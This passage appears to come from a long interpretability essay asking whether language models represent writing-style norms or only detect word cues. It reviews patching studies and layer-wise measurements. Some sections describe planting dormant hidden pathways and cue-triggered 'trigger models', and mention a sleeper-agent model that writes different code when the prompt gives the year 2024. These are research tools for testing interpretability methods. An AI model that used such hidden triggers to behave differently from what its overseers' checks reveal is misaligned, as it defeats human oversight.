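| Story 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 |
| Story 1, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 |
| Story 2, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 |

The injection makes the model treat both stories as articles. For Story 1, it does this by activating unit 3, which no real text activates. For Story 2, it activates unit 1 to the same value as in Article 1, so checking the units individually would reveal nothing wrong. But unit 1 is above zero in Story 2 only because h₄ is 0.5, and h₄ is zero in both real articles.

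An altered activation can also produce normal behavior in one context and cause an error in another, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in varied contexts. To test a "research paper" direction, a researcher would inject it into many kinds of request, because normal output on requests about lighthouses doesn't rule out strange output on others.

### When part of an activation has more effect than the whole

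Learned directions often change the output more than copying the entire activation does. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show in *Whose Effect Is It?* that the training objective can produce this extra change, so a larger effect doesn't necessarily mean that the direction has isolated the concept more cleanly.

They prove that if a researcher splits an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts add up approximately to the effect of patching the whole. Makelov's tiny network is linear, so the sum there is exact. With the same donor and recipient, the effects along three perpendicular directions are:

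- (0.707, 0.707, 0): +4
- (0.707, −0.707, 0): −4
- (0, 0, 1): +4

The total effect is 4, the full difference between the outputs, so one part can have a larger effect only if the other parts push the output back. In this network, the most effective direction is about (0.44, 0.55, 0.71). Its effect of 8.3 moves the output from 1 to 9.3, well past the donor's 5. An objective that always rewards a larger effect will select this direction, even though no input of 5 could produce such an output.

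Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this at the last activation before the output, where copying the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole prompt. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained by DAS had 3.0 times that effect on the choice between "terrible" and "great" after a film review. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. When they changed only the objective, from producing the largest possible effect to matching the effect of replacing the prompt, the result was close to a match across fourteen models.

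At earlier layers too, DAS usually had a larger effect than copying the whole activation, sometimes at places where copying had no significant effect. In a test of context norms, if copying the whole activation closes 30% of the style gap and changing only a learned direction closes 90%, the extra 60 points are not evidence of a stronger norm representation.

An excess can also arise when the intervention works for the right reason. If the donor asks for a story in academic wording and the recipient asks for an article in plain wording, copying the whole activation transfers both the story setting and the academic wording. These push the style in opposite directions, so copying the setting alone may have more effect. Repeating the comparison with donors and recipients that share their wording would help show whether this explains the excess.

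### Hidden pathways with a known answer

In an ordinary model, nobody knows in advance which successful interventions used the normal pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted extra pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters to create cases where this is known. The models chose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

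Each planted unit computes

ReLU(u·x − b)

Here x is the input to a later layer, u is a chosen direction and b is slightly higher than any value that u·x reaches on the benchmark prompts. The unit therefore stays at zero on all of them, and the models' answers don't change. An intervention that pushes u·x above b activates the unit. To label a successful intervention, the researchers switched off the planted units. If the answer flipped, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

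The researchers ran about 1.4 million interventions across 928 configurations. When DAS trained on the pronoun task in a model with easily detectable pathways, those pathways supplied more than half of the preference for the new answer in 81% to 100% of its successes. On the verb task, the range was 0.2% to 76%, depending on the model and the type of pathway. DAS still sometimes succeeded on the pronoun task after the researchers barred it from the directions that normally carried the information.

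The table shows how well the tested methods separate these false successes from genuine ones, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Detection method | Pathway pushes neurons outside their normal range | Every neuron stays in range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from nearby normal activations at the patched place | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Restricting later neurons to their normal ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
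| The same, after moving later activations towards nearby normal ones | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from normal activations often did worse than chance at separating false successes from genuine ones, because the false successes tended to lie closer to normal. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small change alter the answer. Checking how unusual a patched activation looks would therefore help little in a norm study.

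The other two methods measure how much of the model's preference disappears when later layers are forced to behave as they do on real prompts with the same answer. Their high scores in the middle column partly follow from their design, since they test for exactly the kind of activity that those pathways produce. The last column is the harder test because it resembles steered Story 2 above, where each unit looks normal but the combination of values behind it does not.

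Changing how DAS is trained can also help. In GPT-2, Liu and Chen added a training penalty for moving later activations away from normal ones. On the pronoun task, the share of DAS's successes that came mainly from planted pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while its success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. Liu and Chen have not tried the penalty on the larger models.

In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on later neurons being outside their normal range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on the verb task depended on out-of-range neurons when DAS could not use the main directions. The low rates are only partly reassuring, because the same criterion caught 80% to 94% of the false successes from easily detectable pathways but at most 2.6% of those where every neuron stayed in range.

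### Maps that can fit any hypothesis

Researchers often use interventions to support the larger claim that a network implements a particular algorithm. For context norms, the algorithm might identify the setting, look up the rule and choose a style. Causal abstraction formalizes this kind of claim by mapping each variable in the algorithm, such as the rule, to a part of the network's activations. The claim holds if changing a variable in the algorithm leads to the same output as changing the matching part of the network.

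*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, a map of unlimited complexity can match any network to any algorithm. For example, suppose a network only counts academic words, but every prompt gives it a slightly different activation. The map could be a lookup table that lists every activation with the right setting and rule. To change the rule from hedging to narrating, it would swap the activation for one that makes the network narrate. Every intervention would then have the predicted result, even though the map, not the network, looked up the rule.

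Most studies use only linear maps, on the assumption that models store concepts as directions. Sutter and colleagues argue that causal abstraction is uninformative without some assumption of this kind, and that without linearity there is no principled way to balance a map's simplicity against its accuracy. But using only linear maps does not rule out misleading results. The misleading direction in the tiny network is linear, and so was the one Makelov and colleagues found in a layer with random weights.

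Further limits make the claim more informative. The researcher should choose the type of map before seeing the test results, fit it on some topics and wordings, and test it on others. The researcher should then fit the same type of map to a rival algorithm that only counts academic words. If this type of map matches the network to both algorithms equally well, the result does not favour either. The map should also fail on a network with random weights, and the researcher should compare its effect with that of the whole activation.

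Another option is to find the parts of the activation without rewarding any effect on the output. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divide the activation space so that each activation lies as close as possible to its nearest neighbour within each part. They ran five tests based on known mechanisms in GPT-2 small, four of them on the mechanism for completing names, and measured whether the effect of patching was concentrated in a few parts. The score is 0 when the effect is spread evenly and approaches 1 when a single part accounts for all of it. Their method averaged 0.71, against 0.56 for the best alternative and 0.21 for a random division. Because the method doesn't reward large effects, such a reward can't explain the effect of a part it finds, but there may be no part that corresponds to a norm.

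### Calibrating the tests on models with known mechanisms

Before applying these tests to an ordinary model, a researcher should check that they give the right answer on models whose mechanism is known. One design is to fine-tune two copies of a base model on the same requests to write short pieces for two invented magazines. A notice in each request states which magazine currently requires the present tense and which requires the past, and the tenses swap at random. Half of the requests for each magazine contain several words from a list of 50.

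The copies differ only in their training answers. The tense in those answers follows the magazine's current rule for the norm model and the number of listed words for the trigger model. The norm model has to combine the magazine and the notice, because neither alone predicts the tense of its answers.

The researcher first checks that both models behave as intended on new topics, with new descriptions of the magazines and the rules. A colleague then runs the full set of tests without knowing which model is which. The candidate feature from the norm model can also serve as the positive control that Ma and colleagues' search for counterexamples lacked.

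One norm model and one trigger model are too few to estimate the tests' error rates. Suppose the researcher trains ten of each from different random starting points, and the tests indicate a norm representation in nine of the norm models and two of the trigger models. A positive result is then 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times as likely from a norm model as from a trigger model. If both mechanisms seemed equally likely beforehand, a positive result raises the probability of a norm representation from 50% to 82%. Even with no false positives among the ten trigger models, the true false positive rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

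Training a model to behave in a certain way does not guarantee that it uses a particular mechanism. The norm model might rely on an unplanned cue in the notices, which is why the new descriptions matter. We can be more certain of a mechanism built directly into the weights. Liu and Chen mention transformers compiled from written programs and partly synthetic models with known circuits. Their own method could connect a count of listed words to the choice of tense. Building a norm by hand would be much harder, because the model has to work out the setting from ordinary language.

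Some existing models could serve as examples of cue detection. Shaib and colleagues' fine-tuned models learned to rely on links between sentence templates and topics, and the sleeper agent described earlier writes different code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. A researcher would first have to find out whether the sleeper agent responds to the digits or represents the date.

The planted mechanisms must also be about as hard to detect as the natural ones might be. A trigger that depends on a single rare word would be easy to find, so the tests would look better than they are. The researcher should therefore also train trigger models that add up weak evidence from all 50 words, and plant a few dormant pathways like those of Liu and Chen in both kinds of model.

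## Whether a network can have both

Each magazine model in the calibration design learns only one mechanism, but an ordinary model may have learned both. A critic could object that norms and cues are a false choice, because a language model receives only tokens and so can infer the setting only from words. Its early layers have to detect words, and its later layers may combine what they detect into something more abstract.

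In the lighthouse request, an early layer might respond separately to "ascertains" and "short story", while a later layer represents the fact that the user wants a story. A researcher who examined the early layer would correctly report cue detectors, and one who examined the later layer would correctly report a representation of the setting. The question of whether there is a norm or only cues would then apply to a particular component at a particular layer, not the whole model.

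### Abstraction from simpler detectors

The philosophical case for this view starts from John Locke's puzzle about triangles. Locke wrote that the general idea of a triangle can't be the idea of a right-angled or equilateral one, although every triangle anyone sees is of some particular kind. In *Empiricism without Magic*, Buckner argues that image-recognition networks show how experience of particular triangles could still lead to the general category.

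These networks alternate between two operations. Each filter detects a feature, such as a vertical edge, at one place. Pooling then passes on only the highest value from several neighbouring filters. If four filters have the values 0, 0, 0.9 and 0, the pooled value is 0.9, and it stays at 0.9 if the edge moves one place to the left. The next layer can therefore detect a corner even when the edges are not in exact positions. After many repetitions, the network can recognise shapes and objects that vary widely in size, position and angle.

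Buckner calls such variation "nuisance variation" and uses it to define degrees of abstraction. For a given range of classification tasks, one format is more abstract than another if it better tolerates the nuisance variation that makes those tasks hard, which for context norms includes variation in wording.

Transformers don't have this kind of pooling, but the definition applies to them too, and it shows that abstraction alone is not enough. Suppose the four filters detected "hypothesis", "methodological", "ascertains" and "subsequently". The pooled value would be the same whichever word appeared, so it would be more abstract than the output of any one filter. It would still be high for the lighthouse story, because it would only detect that one of the cue words was present.

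Vision research has found the same combination of abstraction and error. Early units in image networks detect colours and edges, and later ones respond to categories of object, according to the review of earlier work in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023). *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes a more abstract case in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. One neuron near the end of CLIP's image network responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and pictures of the written word "spider". A face neuron in an older network responded to photographs, but not significantly to drawings or text.

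CLIP's ability to use written words also makes it easy to fool. When the researchers overlaid the word "iPod" eight times on a picture of a meerkat, the model gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. Adding the word doesn't change which object is in the picture, just as adding "methodological framework" to a story doesn't make it a paper. OpenAI, which developed CLIP, reports that its "finance" neuron responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and that activating it can make the model classify a dog as a piggy bank. Goh and colleagues compare their neurons to topic features and warn that the term "concept neurons" could encourage people to overinterpret them.

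Later layers in language models are not necessarily more abstract either. Ma and colleagues found many cue-driven features in middle-to-late layers, and Kialy and colleagues found about as many shared slang features at layer 9 as at layer 20.

### Evaluating a condition and acting on it

Some evidence from language models supports the critic's picture of successive stages. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) tested whether a model evaluates a condition in one place and chooses the answer word in another. They gave models a rule such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", eight examples and a new number.

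The recipient prompt contains a number above 5, so its condition is true and its answer is "dog". The two most informative donor prompts swap the words in the rule, so that numbers above 5 lead to "cat". The researchers copied the last token's activation from each donor into the recipient, one layer at a time. The table shows how often this changed Gemma-3-4B's answer. It includes runs that started from a false condition and runs with the words "fox" and "owl".

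| Donor | Condition | Donor's answer | Changed at layers 20–22 | Changed at layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped rule, number above 5 | True | cat | 0% | 99% |
| Swapped rule, number 5 or below | False | dog | 97–100% | 0% |

At layers 20 to 22, the recipient switched to "cat" after receiving an activation from a donor whose answer was "dog". The activation must have carried the information that the condition was false, and the recipient applied its own rule to it. At layer 23, the recipient gave the donor's answer instead. Copying the activation at the number had the most effect at layers 14 and 15 and none by layer 20, so the model seems to process the number first, then move the result to the last token and choose a word.

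The study tested three models in six languages, and 17 of the 18 combinations met a preset criterion for isolating the condition. The stages were not always adjacent. In Qwen3-8B, the condition was clearest at layer 23, but the answer word did not dominate until layer 30, and the change between them was gradual.

The activation at layers 20 to 22 might encode the size of the number rather than whether the condition is true, because both versions of the rule use the same threshold. Copying activations between a rule with a threshold of 3 and one with a threshold of 7 would help distinguish the two, since the number 5 satisfies only the first. Thavarasa and Sukumar acknowledge that they did not run this test. They did find similar results with other conditions, including whether a letter is a vowel.

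The second stage was much less general. The researchers trained a small set of directions to switch the answer between "dog" and "cat". These worked on every new prompt with those two words, but on at most 1.3% of prompts with "fox" and "owl". In Gemma-3-4B, they also worked on "dog" and "cat" in almost all Tamil and Chinese prompts. The directions therefore depended on the answer words, not on the language of the rule.

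A model might similarly evaluate the setting in its middle layers and then promote hedges, citations and definitions through separate directions, without a single later state for "write academically". To look for the first stage, a researcher could replace the number with a request from the same-words pairs, and the rule with "if the request is for a paper, output dog, otherwise output cat". A positive result would show that the model can evaluate the setting when told to, but not that it does so when it chooses a style.

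### One relation and several pathways

A state that many prompts share can still have different effects on the output. Shu (2026) studied this in *Shared Relations, Specific Choices* with prompts such as "Lina wears red. Niko wears blue. Now Lina wears". Each person could wear either of two colours, and the prompt could end with either name, which gives eight versions. The relation studied was whether the two colours matched.

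In the middle layers, most of the signal for this relation (measured by squared length) was the same whichever person the prompt asked about. This shared part was 94% of the signal in GPT-2 Small, 87% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 82% in Llama-3.2-1B. A single direction calculated from one set of names captured 80% to 89% of the shared signal for new names.

Changing the names weakened the signal much less than changing the wording. When different words stood for the same category, the relation's share of the measured variation fell from 48% to 6% in Qwen2.5 and from 56% to 8% in Llama 3.2. Much of the original signal may therefore have come from detecting a repeated word.

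Shu then added the same vector, at the same strength, to two sets of prompts in Qwen2.5. In prompts with "orange" and "purple" as the answers, the vector strengthened the model's preference for the answer about the right person by 0.0030 in log-odds. In prompts that assigned words to categories, with "red" and "blue" as the answers, it weakened the preference by 0.0022. Both effects are tiny, but their 95% intervals exclude zero. A "paper" feature might likewise add hedges after one kind of request and remove them after another.

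The effect can also take several routes through the later layers. Shu held the outputs of selected attention layers, MLPs or both at their original values, then measured how much of the effect of a very small injection remained. The table shows each route's contribution, multiplied by 1,000.

| Route through the selected late layers | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither attention nor MLPs | +4.2 | −0.7 |
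| Attention only | +4.2 | −12.7 |
| MLPs only | −2.5 | −0.1 |
| Both | −0.6 | +6.0 |
| Total | +5.2 | −7.4 |

In Llama 3.2, blocking the selected MLPs would nearly double the total effect, from −7.4 to −13.4, because it would remove the route that partly offsets the others. A feature can therefore have a small overall effect even when the model uses it heavily. However, Shu's routes all transmit the same relation, so these results show that routes can compete but don't show that one carries cues and another carries a norm.

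### What the distinction still means

Every model needs to detect words. People also infer the setting from words, yet they can distinguish a story that quotes a paper from a paper that quotes a story. The two hypotheses differ on whether the model's later states track the cues or the setting when the two don't match. If every state that influences the style follows the cues in such cases, the model has no working representation of the norm, even if it combines the cues over many layers.

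A network might also connect many cues to many style choices through one shared state, or connect each cue to each choice separately. If 50 cues can each influence six aspects of style, such as hedging and citation, separate connections take 300 links and a shared state takes 56. A prompt can help distinguish these arrangements by introducing a new name, as in "Halvern is a journal of marine biology", and asking for a piece for Halvern. Once the model connects Halvern with journals, all six aspects should change together if it uses a shared state, whereas only some might change if it uses separate links.

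A shared state could still be a sum of cues, so this test can't replace the cue-conflict prompts. A model could also represent the setting accurately but link it separately to each aspect of style. "Setting representation" would then describe the model well, but "norm representation" would suggest more unity than it has.

The distinction would be empty if a combination of cues matched the setting so completely that no possible prompt could separate them. No experiment could then favour "responds to this combination" over "represents the setting". But such a combination would have to depend on word order, quotation, negation and definitions given many sentences earlier. It would not be a cue detector in the sense used here, because a cue detector responds to the cues whatever the setting.

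For any simpler detector, a researcher can try to write a prompt on which it and a representation of the norm would give different results. A detector that counts words will fail on same-words pairs, and one that uses only short phrases will fail if the description of what Halvern publishes comes 200 words before the request for a piece. Failing to find such a prompt is weaker evidence than finding one. If 300 randomly chosen prompts show no difference, the two could still differ on up to about 1% of prompts of that kind, at 95% confidence, and they might differ often on other kinds.

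### Plotting the two effects by layer

The dispute is then about measurements. The researcher calculates the setting effect and the wording effect at every layer and plots both. The prompts could combine the same-words pairs, in both templates, with a sentence about the lighthouse keeper in academic or narrative wording.

At each layer, the researcher uses half of the topics to calculate one direction for setting and one for wording, from activations averaged over the tokens of the request. The effects are the differences along these directions on the other topics, divided by the standard deviation among prompts of the same type. Here are imaginary results for three models:

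| Profile | Effect | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure cue account | Setting | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| | Wording | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Staged account | Setting | 0.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| | Wording | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Parallel pathways | Setting | 0.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| | Wording | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

In the pure cue profile, the setting effect never rises. In the staged profile, it rises as the wording effect falls. In the parallel profile, both effects remain large. But the wording effect might not fall so clearly in a real staged model. Buckner cites evidence that the deepest layers of image networks contain the most accessible information about nuisance variables, so information about wording could also remain after the model has stopped using it.

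The size of each effect should be plotted separately, because a ratio can mislead. In Shu's GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 results, the relation's share of the signal at the last token fell by 39 and 62 percentage points between the middle and deep layers, only because the signals for the individual colours grew faster than the relation's own signal, which also grew. Averaging over languages can also make a sharp change look gradual. Thavarasa and Sukumar found that the answer word took over in Gemma-3-12B at layers ranging from 29 to 35, depending on the language.

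The curves show what information is present, but an intervention is needed to show which of that information the model uses. Suppose that replacing narrative wording with academic wording adds four hedges per 1,000 words to a story. The researcher then repeats the replacement while holding the setting state in the middle layers at its original value. If the replacement now adds only 0.3 hedges, the wording affects hedging almost entirely through the setting state, as the staged account predicts. If it still adds 3.8, the wording affects hedging through a separate pathway. Hedging and vocabulary may give different results in the same model, so each aspect of style has to be measured separately.
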